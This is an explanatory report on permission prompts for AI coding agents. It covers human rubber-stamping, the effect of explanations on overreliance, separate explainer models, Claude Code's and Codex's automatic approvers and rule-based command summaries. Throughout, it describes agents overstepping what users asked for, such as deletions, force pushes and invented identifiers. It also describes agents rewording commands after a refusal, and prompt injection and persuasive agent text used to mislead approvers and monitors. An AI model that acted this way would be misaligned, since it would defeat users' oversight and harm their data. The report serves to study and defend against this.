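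The survey asked 203 respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. This small difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.41 to 1.42) is also consistent with a fairly large benefit from careful habits. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) less often approved four of the seven types of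 action without a close look, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though developers who read diffs may simply be more careful in general.

Respondents who knew about the risks tended to review actions less closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more quickly, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval. These associations come from a sample that was not meant to be representative, and they rely on what people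 remember and are willing to admit.

The survey measured attention, so it doesn't show whether quick approvals were wrong. It also doesn't distinguish developers who couldn't understand a command from those who didn't try. An explanation gives the first group information they lack, but it may only give the second group something shorter to skim. About half of the respondents said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Explanations might help these developers, but they might also miss problems in an explanation that looks plausible.

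### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

Explanations may well help people judge a command, but an approval rate can't establish that. If 1% of calls are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of calls. A person who approves 93% could be refusing every harmful call along with some harmless ones, or approving every harmful call and refusing harmless ones for other reasons. The rise to 97% is also ambiguous, because newer models may propose better commands. The figures also cover only the calls that still produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some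 Bash commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's plans that they reject. People evidently can push back on what an agent proposes. But plans are open to revision, and someone may reject a safe one because they would prefer a different design. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of how well people detect danger, or of whether they would read a command's description as closely as they read a plan.

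The same announcement reports a more relevant controlled study, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

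Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early, and about 5% of the time when they had already seen 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. But the post doesn't include how the vendor timed the swap, so some of the drop could have another cause. For example, testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less attentive from the start.

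People may do somewhat better in real work than this result suggests, because the testers' own files weren't at stake and Anthropic published the result in support of a decision to replace manual approval. Even so, a catch rate of 17% at best is very low. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, a person who reads the commands was assumed to spot 6 of the 10 harmful ones. At the testers' overall rate, that person would spot between 1 and 2.

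The post doesn't say whether the testers saw a description above the dangerous command or, if they did, what it said. If the prompt still displayed a sentence like "Run the test suite", the study came close to simulating a prompt injection, and the sentence may have misled people. If the description accurately stated the danger, most testers approved the command despite a plain-English warning, and better explanations probably wouldn't help much. If there was no description, the result measures how people handle bare commands.

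### Reasons in smartphone permission requests

Smartphone permission prompts have for years included explanations written by the party that wants the permission, as an agent's approval prompts do. When an app requests access to the camera or the user's location, its developer can add a sentence to the prompt explaining the request.

*The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) tested how developers' reasons for iPhone permission requests affect users' decisions. Participants saw screenshots of requests with and without a reason and decided whether to allow them. The 568 participants approved 74% of the requests with a reason and 66% of those without, a statistically significant difference, according to Xu's summary, *The Effect of Developer Specified Explanations for Permission Requests*. The researchers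 also showed participants a request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 reasons. Participants rated some reasons higher than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between reasons.

Adding a reason raised approval by eight percentage points. Xu also concludes that people usually don't care about the content of the reason or don't understand it, but that is a little too strong for the evidence. If the researchers spread the participants evenly, each wording reached only about 40 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

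*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), a later experiment, used working mock-ups instead of screenshots. Its 473 participants tried versions of 30 apps that asked for permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without a reason. Across about 1,800 requests, people who were given a reason granted permission more often and rated their own decisions more favorably. Both effects were stronger when the request came at launch, before people had seen what the app did.

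People's own assessment is a poor test of an explanation. In *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), 960 participants each imagined installing four apps and answered their permission requests. Some requests included a promise that the app would not collect or transfer personal data outside the phone. Participants could not check this promise, but it multiplied the odds of approval by 1.43. For an average participant who saw the most basic request, that corresponds to a rise in the probability of approval from about 64% to about 72%. The promise also made people feel better informed and more in control.

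Naming the feature that needed the permission had no significant effect on people's decisions, but they felt better informed and more satisfied. Even a sentence that only referred them to a privacy policy on a website made them feel slightly better informed, although it told them nothing about the request. Users could therefore tell a company that they like the descriptions in its approval prompts even if those descriptions haven't improved their decisions.

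Giving a reason for a request doesn't always make people more likely to approve it. *Approximate vs Precise*, a randomised experiment with 2,579 Android users in the United States, varied whether an app gave a reason for wanting the user's location and how good the reason was. It found no effect from either, but the kind of app did matter. Of those who allowed access, 90.7% gave a ride-hailing app their precise location, while 71.3% gave a local news app only an approximate one. These users seem to have relied on what they already knew about each app's purpose, much as a developer might compare a command with the task they gave the agent. But most also let a wallpaper app have their location, so they were not consistently cautious.

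This null result may differ from the others because of the permission involved. Most people already have a view on sharing their location, so a sentence from the app adds little. Someone facing an unfamiliar shell command has much less to judge it by and might rely more on the sentence, though this is a guess.

Most of these smartphone tests also had no objectively right answer. A person who learns that an app uses the camera to scan documents may sensibly switch from refusing to approving. An increase in approvals could therefore mean that people are judging better or merely complying, and experiments on tasks with known answers can distinguish the two.

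### When the AI is wrong

In research on how people use AI advice, overreliance means following a wrong suggestion. Explanations were supposed to reduce it, because a person who sees the AI's reasons should be able to notice when they are bad.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). The 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

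The AI's help raised accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. The explanations had little net effect because, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

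The logic questions come closest to testing a false description. No automated method could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, including the wrong ones, all in the same tone. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants who received an explanation read a competent argument for it. The result suggests that a well-written argument can make a false answer harder to reject, although the researchers weren't studying deception as such.

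The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% on the questions the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes and learned to trust it less. If so, explanations do the least harm to people who can already judge for themselves.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people did far worse when an AI was wrong than when they had no AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

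The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last column shows the results under what the researchers call cognitive forcing, where participants had to ask for the suggestion, answer once before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Questions | No AI | AI with explanation | The same, with cognitive forcing |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

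Participants could spot the AI's mistake just by comparing its explanation with the picture. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised but left out the one with by far the most carbohydrates. The tidy-up command that included a tilde posed the same kind of problem, since its description covered everything except the tilde, which was the part that mattered.

Cognitive forcing helped, but people still did worse than those without any AI. They also found these versions more complex, and they generally gave better ratings to the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong. The study doesn't show how much of the harm came from the explanations, because every participant who received a suggestion also received an explanation. Bansal and colleagues separated the two and found a smaller effect.

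The first row of the table shows why a harmful kind of help can be popular. Based on the totals, people were right about 72% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 40% for people answering the same questions alone. If these rates stayed constant, the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 44% of the time. But an average counts every mistake equally, and wrongly approving a deletion can do far more harm than wrongly refusing a test run. Descriptions that are almost always right could therefore make most approvals quicker and better while making rare disasters more likely.

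In a more recent study, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, language models decided whether to allow or deny access requests. Participants who had disagreed with a model then read its reasoning, and about half of them changed their minds. The article doesn't establish that their new answers were better. In sensitive cases the models tended to be more cautious than people, so some participants probably moved from allowing a request to denying it. Explanations can evidently persuade people to refuse as well as to approve, depending on which decision they support. An agent describes an action it has already decided to take, so its description nearly always favours approval.

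Explanations don't have to increase overreliance and may reduce it, as the title of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) states. This may depend on whether the explanation makes an answer easier to check. "Deletes every file under `build`" gives the reader a folder name to look for in the command, which makes a second path beside it easier to notice, while "Tidies up the project" gives them nothing to look for. A reader who doesn't understand any of the command can't check either explanation.

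### How far these results apply to approval prompts

Participants in these experiments could read the beer review or look at the meal for themselves. Someone who can't read a shell command has no such independent evidence, so a false description in an approval prompt could mislead them more. A true description can also help them more, because it says what the command means, whereas the experiments' explanations mostly told people why an AI had reached an answer to a question they already understood.

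Mistakes were also far more common in the experiments than harmful calls are likely to be in ordinary work. The AI was wrong on at least 16% of the questions, and in Bansal and colleagues' study, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. A developer may approve hundreds of accurate descriptions before seeing a false one, and may not find out that it was false, so developers would probably check less than the participants did. Knowing the project could partly make up for this, since a developer may recognise an important folder that a paid tester would not.

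Anthropic's automatic approver, which is a model, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The client removes the agent's other text, including the descriptions of its tool calls, which Claude Code's manual prompt does show to people. Anthropic's reason is that the agent could otherwise talk the approver into a bad decision. When its engineers tried including the agent's messages and the tools' output, the approver did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. They added both kinds of text together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own words, and people may not react as a model does.

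None of these experiments compared true and false descriptions of the same agent commands. Such an experiment would show some participants no description, some an accurate one and some a reassuring but false one, for both harmless and harmful calls. It would need people who can read shell commands and people who can't, and the harmful calls would have to be rare enough that participants settle into a routine. Some system tests use simulated approvers, but these can't replace human participants here because the open question is how real people divide their attention.

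Such an experiment would supply two numbers that matter for harmful calls. Call *g* the fall in approvals when a description reveals the harm, and *l* the rise in approvals when a description hides it, both compared with showing no description. If a share *t* of harmful calls have descriptions that reveal the harm, descriptions prevent more harmful approvals than they cause when

t × g > (1 − t) × l

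Suppose people approve 86% of harmful calls when they see only the command, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and that this falls to 50% with a description that reveals the harm and rises to 100% with one that hides it. Then *g* is 36 points and *l* is 14, and descriptions help on balance if they reveal the harm in more than 28% of harmful calls. In the earlier example, descriptions revealed the harm in 7 out of 10 cases when the harmful calls were honest mistakes, well above that threshold. When an attacker was behind every harmful call, no description revealed the harm.

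The 50% is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If people who have stopped reading commands have also stopped reading descriptions, approvals might fall only from 86% to 84%. Descriptions would then have to reveal the harm in at least seven out of eight harmful calls to be worth showing, assuming that everyone still approved the calls with false descriptions.

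## Separate explainer models

The client could show a second model's explanation of the tool call beside or instead of the agent's. An attacker would then have to mislead both models, and the agent's own misunderstandings would not automatically reach the person approving the call.

How well a separate explainer model works depends on what the client lets it read, which model the client uses, what the model returns, and whether a person still makes the decision. Most of the published evidence comes from automatic approvers, which need similar inputs.

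### The explanation key in Claude Code

Claude Code used to have a separate explainer. At an approval prompt for a Bash or PowerShell command, a person could press Ctrl+E to see an explanation of the command, which Anthropic describes as model-generated. The feature probably existed by 9 January 2026, when Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an improvement to a "permission explainer". The launch date is uncertain because that entry doesn't name the key and no entry in the ten weeks before it announces such a feature. The release notes for 1 September list the explainer's removal in version 2.1.257 (Anthropic, 2026).

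Neither the release notes nor the documentation gives a reason for the removal. Anthropic had begun making auto mode the default on 14 August, which meant fewer approval prompts to explain. On 26 August it added a tip to Bash prompts that let users switch to auto mode with one keystroke. The timing is consistent with Anthropic replacing manual review instead of improving it, but low use, cost or poor explanations could also be the reason.

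The explainer also rated risk. In January, Anthropic stopped it from marking routine work, such as installing npm packages or running tests, as medium risk. People soon ignore a warning that appears on every install. But an npm package can run its own scripts during installation, so a few installs are dangerous, and a rating for installs in general would be wrong about them.

People also had to press a key to see the explanation. This has some merit, since having to ask for the AI's suggestion was one of the forms of cognitive forcing that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. But someone who has just read "Install the missing test package" has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so the key was most useful to people who knew they didn't understand the command.

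### What the explainer reads

The simplest explainer receives only the raw arguments. Given `rm -rf build dist tmp ~`, its input omits the oddly named folder that misled the agent, so it is less likely to treat the tilde as debris and should report that the command deletes the home directory. A Cursor user can get this kind of explanation by pasting a command into a separate chat, as *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)* advises. Without information about the project, this explainer can report that `rm -r legacy/` deletes a folder, but not that the folder holds a database the owner must keep.

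An explainer that sees only the tool call can still receive hostile text, because arguments often contain ordinary language, such as a commit message, a comment in a script or the body of an email. An attacker who controls what the agent writes can use these arguments to pass text to the explainer. Removing the agent's description doesn't prevent this, because the agent writes the other arguments too. The client can label the arguments as data and tell the explainer not to follow instructions in them, but a language model may follow them anyway. No choice of inputs removes this risk, since the explainer has to read the call to explain it.

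If the explainer also receives the user's request, it can flag a mismatch, such as a command that uploads a folder when the user asked only for a repaired test. Anthropic tried giving its automatic approver only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input. These messages are mostly safe to include, but people paste error logs and web pages into them, and any hostile text there then appears to come from the user.

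According to Anthropic, the approver also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. If the user wrote the file, it works like an extension of the request. In a project downloaded from someone else, it may contain a stranger's instructions.

The agent's own messages can show an explainer what a command is for, but they can also pass on the agent's mistakes. If the messages include "the folder named `~` is leftover debris", the explainer may well repeat it. Anthropic was worried about more persuasive claims, such as that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier or that a target definitely belonged to the agent. If the explainer repeats such claims as fact, people may trust them more because they seem to come from another source.

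Earlier tool outputs contain many of the facts that a person would want, which might include the test script behind `npm test` or the "do not delete" notice in the `legacy` folder. They can also show where a value came from. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. An approver that can't see the agent's search results can't tell whether the agent found a job's identifier or invented it.

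Anthropic accepts that loss because hostile text usually enters through tool outputs, and it argues that an approver rarely needs them. For example, sending a file of passwords to an unknown address goes against the user's wishes whatever the agent had read. This is a good argument for an approver, which can block a deletion because nobody asked for one. It is weaker for an explainer, because a useful explanation has to include what the person would lose.

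A narrower way to supply facts is to have the client collect them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the approver whether the project has any such work. An attacker has almost no way to insert text into a yes-or-no answer. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the approver mainly with context of this kind, including whether a repository was public. On attacks Apollo had held out, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were synthetic, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen facts can help considerably.

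An explainer could also look things up for itself. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the approver in Codex can make read-only checks but rarely does. In the related task of reviewing code, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers caught more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when they could search the whole project and run code. An explainer with the same freedom could open the `legacy` folder and find the notice, but it could also open a file that an attacker had prepared.

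### The same model or another one

Using the agent's own model as the explainer is convenient, but the agent and the explainer then have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model lacks information about what an obscure flag does, both descriptions will be wrong. Hostile text that works on the agent may also work on the explainer if it reaches the explainer.

A fresh call to the same model still makes a difference because its task is different. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has no such task to finish and no earlier decision to defend. This argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't report a test that isolates the effect.

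A different model may have different gaps, but it may also be weaker. When Claude Code sends requests to an approver, it uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, even if the agent runs on a larger model. Users have been able to choose another approver since version 2.1.302. OpenAI launched its approver on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting, and reports that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. The strongest model available should therefore be the most accurate, and it will often be the one already running the agent. It may not be the most resistant to attack, however. In Anthropic's tests with a trained attacker, Sonnet 5 was more resistant as an agent than the larger Claude models were.

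### How the two automatic approvers work

Claude Code uses fixed rules to settle many calls before they reach an approver. In auto mode, it allows most reads and most edits inside the project, and sends most shell commands and network requests to the approver. Anthropic's engineers describe an approver with two stages. The first gives a single-token yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the call, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before giving a final answer.

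The approver is instructed to judge a call by its real effect, not its surface wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the approver has to assess the script, which it can read in the earlier tool call that created the file. If the script was already in the project, its text appears only in a tool output, which the approver doesn't receive. Anthropic's documentation describes no general step that would supply the text.

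Codex relies more on its sandbox. Its approver, Auto-review, reviews a call only when the agent requests an action the sandbox forbids. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

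| Material | Claude Code's approver | Codex's approver |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed call | Yes, without the agent's description | Yes, as the exact approval request |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Codex's approver can therefore gather more information about the situation than Claude Code's can, and an attacker has more ways to reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving a command. They were working on fixes but didn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

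Both companies also have to handle agents that try again after a refusal. OpenAI's Codex gives the agent the reason for the refusal, with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code usually gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". A separate explainer would need a similar limit on repeated attempts, because an agent that can keep rewording a command may eventually produce one whose explanation sounds harmless.

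### What the vendors' error rates measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the share of harmful actions that their approvers let through. The table includes the main results, with OpenAI's detection rates converted to miss rates.

| Approver | Test | Missed |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
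| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic injections in three attack categories | 0.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic injections in all attack categories | 9.8% |

The companies tested their approvers on different cases, so these rows don't show which approver is better. Anthropic's overeager actions came from real sessions, where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. OpenAI wrote synthetic cases because its traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The 0.7% covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside services, and the higher figure below it adds deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI's researchers say the approver mostly let those extra cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that they often agreed with that judgment.

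The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured it with Sonnet 4.6 and has since changed the default model. In the August study with paid testers, the approver missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

False alarms were rare in both systems. Claude Code's approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's approver refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, although users approve so many requests that some of those refusals may have been right.

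In the running example of 1,000 calls with 10 harmful ones, Anthropic's rates would mean stopping about 8 harmful calls and 4 harmless ones, so two out of three alarms would be correct. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 49 would be correct. An explainer with the same rates would show people the same mix of correct and false warnings, which they might reasonably start to ignore.

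Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack both products with the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode's protections, so the approver had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's approver, which appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is therefore better evidence that Codex's approver is useful than that the approver Anthropic was promoting is. OpenAI had already released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

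Real sessions showed a pattern similar to the tests, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so the approver may not account for the whole difference.

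### From verdicts to explanations

All of these figures measure whether the verdict is right, and a verdict can be right even when the explanation behind it is wrong. An approver might block the tidy-up command because it deletes `build`, without noticing the tilde. Conversely, in most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the approver took this as consent to a force push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy.

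A model that makes this mistake could still explain commands well. From its explanation, the person would learn that the command overwrites shared history, and they can judge better than any model whether they meant to allow that. The 17% miss rate may therefore overstate how often the same model would omit the danger from an explanation.

The advantage disappears if people ignore the explanation. A hypothetical model might recognise the danger in 95% of harmful calls but block only 83%, because it sometimes misjudges consent. Used as an explainer, it would stop as many harmful calls only if people refused at least 87% of those whose danger it had stated. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Better explanations might raise that rate considerably, but it would have to rise more than sixfold to reach 87%.

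Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its approver includes a score for the accuracy of its explanations. To measure this, a tester would list the security-relevant facts of each command in advance, then count how many the explanation included and how many it got wrong. The test should include commands whose effects depend on files, because an explainer could interpret shell syntax very well and still have no information about `legacy`. It should also include arguments containing hostile text aimed at the explainer. Without such a test of a particular explainer, its users can only guess its accuracy from the scores of approvers.

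### When both models miss the same call

Two models can catch more than one, but only if they miss different things. Suppose the agent's description hides the harm in 20 of 100 harmful calls, and a separate explainer also hides it in 20 of the 100. The number that both miss depends on how often the explainer fails on the calls where the agent has already failed:

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(explainer misses, given that the agent misses)

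If an agent and a separate explainer each miss 20 of the same 100 harmful calls, the overlap between their errors determines how many calls get two reassuring descriptions. If the errors are independent, both models miss 4% of the calls. If the errors coincide, both miss 20%. If the explainer misses half of the calls the agent misses, both miss 10%. Each model is "80% accurate" in all three cases, so their separate scores don't show how much the explainer adds.

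The 4% figure also assumes that a person refuses whenever either description reveals the harm. If the person instead approves whenever either one sounds reassuring, and the errors are independent, 36% of the harmful calls would get through, which is more than with one description. This is because both descriptions reveal the harm in only 64% of those calls.

Anthropic's approver is similar in that it blocks a call only if both stages object. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore released about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had flagged.

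During a successful attack, it no longer helps that the explainer's errors are independent of the agent's. If the attacker has made the agent's description false in every harmful call, the rate at which both descriptions miss the harm is the explainer's own miss rate on those calls. That rate may be higher than usual if the attacker has also put text in the arguments to mislead the explainer. Of the two descriptions, only the explainer's can reveal the harm in these calls, so a person who treats them as independent evidence overestimates how much evidence they have.

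Even very different models will make some of the same errors. Two models from different companies will both misjudge the deletion of `legacy` if neither can find out what the folder contains, or if both read the agent's mistaken claim that it holds temporary files. Giving the explainer different information from the agent may therefore make its errors more independent than using another company's model would, provided that information includes the facts needed to judge the action.

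Anthropic's study with paid testers allows a rough check of whether people and a model approver miss the same dangerous commands. The approver missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 110 of those 116. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have been expected to approve about 100. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the approver blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Some of the commands may have looked less dangerous to both.

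Two language models trained on much the same text might miss the same harmful calls more often than a person and a model do, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports don't include the figures needed to check. The overlap would be easy to calculate with a large enough set of harmful calls. Anthropic's 52 real cases are too few, because an approver that misses 17% of them leaves only about nine misses on which to test a second model.

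## Summaries computed from the call by fixed rules

A client can also describe a tool call without using a language model. Ordinary code reads the raw arguments, works out what they refer to and prints the result. For the tidy-up command `rm -rf build dist tmp ~`, such code could replace the tilde with a full path, as the shell will, and print this:

```
Deletes these folders and everything in them:
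  /home/ana/shop/build
  /home/ana/shop/dist
  /home/ana/shop/tmp
  /home/ana  (your home directory)
```

In a rule-based summary, code applies fixed rules to the call to describe it. Hostile text can't make the code write something else, and an agent's mistaken belief about a folder doesn't affect the summary. The code also gives the same output for the same input, so its developers can test it thoroughly before release. Attackers can also test it to look for commands that its rules don't cover.

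### "What you see is what you sign"

The idea comes from digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document's bits and a secret key, and it shows that someone with the key signed exactly those bits. People can't read bits, so they depend on a program to display the document. The standard mentioned earlier, "what you see is what you sign", requires the document on the screen to match the one the person signs.

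Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the principle is literally false, because a signer only ever sees one possible representation of the bits. They want the display and the signing device to receive the same bits, and they want the document to mean the same thing to the signer as to anyone who checks the signature later:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

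Here F_S is everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into something readable, F_V is the same for the person checking it, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". In an approval prompt, the shell replaces the person checking, so the user's understanding of the summary has to match how the shell interprets the command. Sending the same command to the screen and the shell is fairly easy, but matching the meanings can be very hard.

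Computing a summary by fixed rules is easiest for payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks to tell the payer the amount and the payee when an online payment requires strong authentication. Any change to either cancels the code that authorises the payment. A regulation can specify these two facts in advance because every such payment has an amount and a payee, and they always mean the same thing.

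A cryptocurrency transaction can call a program stored on a blockchain, and most people can't read the raw data for that call. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* describes a system in which the program's developer publishes a descriptor, a file that maps each of the program's functions to readable fields. Ledger's hardware wallets use the descriptor to show on their own screens what the transaction does, who receives what, and how much. Without a descriptor, the user has to approve data they can't read, which is known as blind signing.

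The Ethereum Foundation took on a shared registry of these descriptors in May, as Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing*. Anyone can contribute one, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Bruikman says blind signing contributed to billions in losses, including the theft from the exchange Bybit.

Even on a hardware wallet, a person has written some of the words on the screen. Unlike an agent, that person writes them before anyone proposes the transaction, and other people can check them. Comparing approval prompts with wallets also makes wallets look somewhat better than they are. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), most mainstream wallets offer only limited help, such as token symbols, addresses and amounts, so users often see only fragments of what they are authorising.

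### Why shell commands are harder than payments

A shell command is a small program, and it may start several others. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) explains why a command's effects are hard to predict. The shell fills in parts of the command while running it, the result depends on the surrounding files and settings, and separate programs written in many languages carry out most of the operations.

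Their example is an updater for the Linux version of Steam, a games platform, which wiped the files of several users. The dangerous line was:

```
rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
```

The variable `$STEAMROOT` was supposed to hold the path to Steam's folder. If the user started the script in a certain way, the variable was empty, and the shell ran `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. The line's text is the same whether or not the variable is empty, so a rule that checks only this line can at most warn that the variable might be empty.

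ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for risky patterns in shell scripts, gives that warning. Lazarek and colleagues then tried it on two versions of the script that differed by one character: a safe one that could never delete everything and an unsafe one that always would. ShellCheck didn't identify the first as safe or the second as certainly wrong.

A single command can behave in many ways. To learn by experiment what `rm` does, *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) had to generate 8,749,056 combinations of flags, arguments and file states. *ShellVis* (2026) lists opaque syntax, invisible state and irreversible operations among the likely reasons why shell scripts are hard even for experts, although it found no formal studies of the problem.

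### Weng's mediator

Weng adapts the signing principle to coding agents with a mediator, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the computer. The mediator intercepts each command and decodes it if necessary. It then looks for facts that matter to security:

- connections to other machines, and which machines
- running code that comes from the network
- reading passwords or keys
- irreversible deletion
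- gaining higher privileges
- writing outside the project

If the command runs a local script, as `python3 deploy.py` does, the mediator checks the script's contents for the same facts. It also tracks where files came from. A script the agent wrote earlier in the session can keep the verdict it received then, while a downloaded script counts as code from the network.

| What the mediator finds | What happens |
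| :- | :- |
| A fact from the list | A prompt names the fact |
| A command it cannot analyse | A prompt marks the command "uninspectable" |
| A trusted tool and no such fact | The command runs without a prompt |

The prompt can still show the agent's description, but only if it is labeled as untrusted. In the earlier attack example, the agent described an upload of login keys as "Install the missing test package". The mediator's prompt should show that the command reads keys and which machine will receive them, with the agent's sentence visibly separate.

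Ideally, the prompt would include every security-relevant fact about the command. Weng accepts that no analyser can achieve this, because it would have to work out what every compiled program does, for example. The more modest aim is for the mediator never to present a consequential command as safe when it isn't. If the mediator can't determine whether a command is safe, it has to report that.

The design also requires that an approval apply only to the exact command shown on the screen. Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, enforces this and analyses the commands. It does not ensure that every command passes through the mediator, or that the agent can't tamper with the prompt or answer it. Weng assumes both, so the tests measure how well the rules analyse commands, not how well the whole system would protect someone using a live agent.

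### What the rules caught and what they couldn't read

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for instance to read protected files or gain privileges, and it yielded 1,330 commands across 478 programs. tldr-pages has 28,798 commands showing normal use of 6,503 tools.

| Result | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
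| :- | -: | -: |
| Prompt that named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

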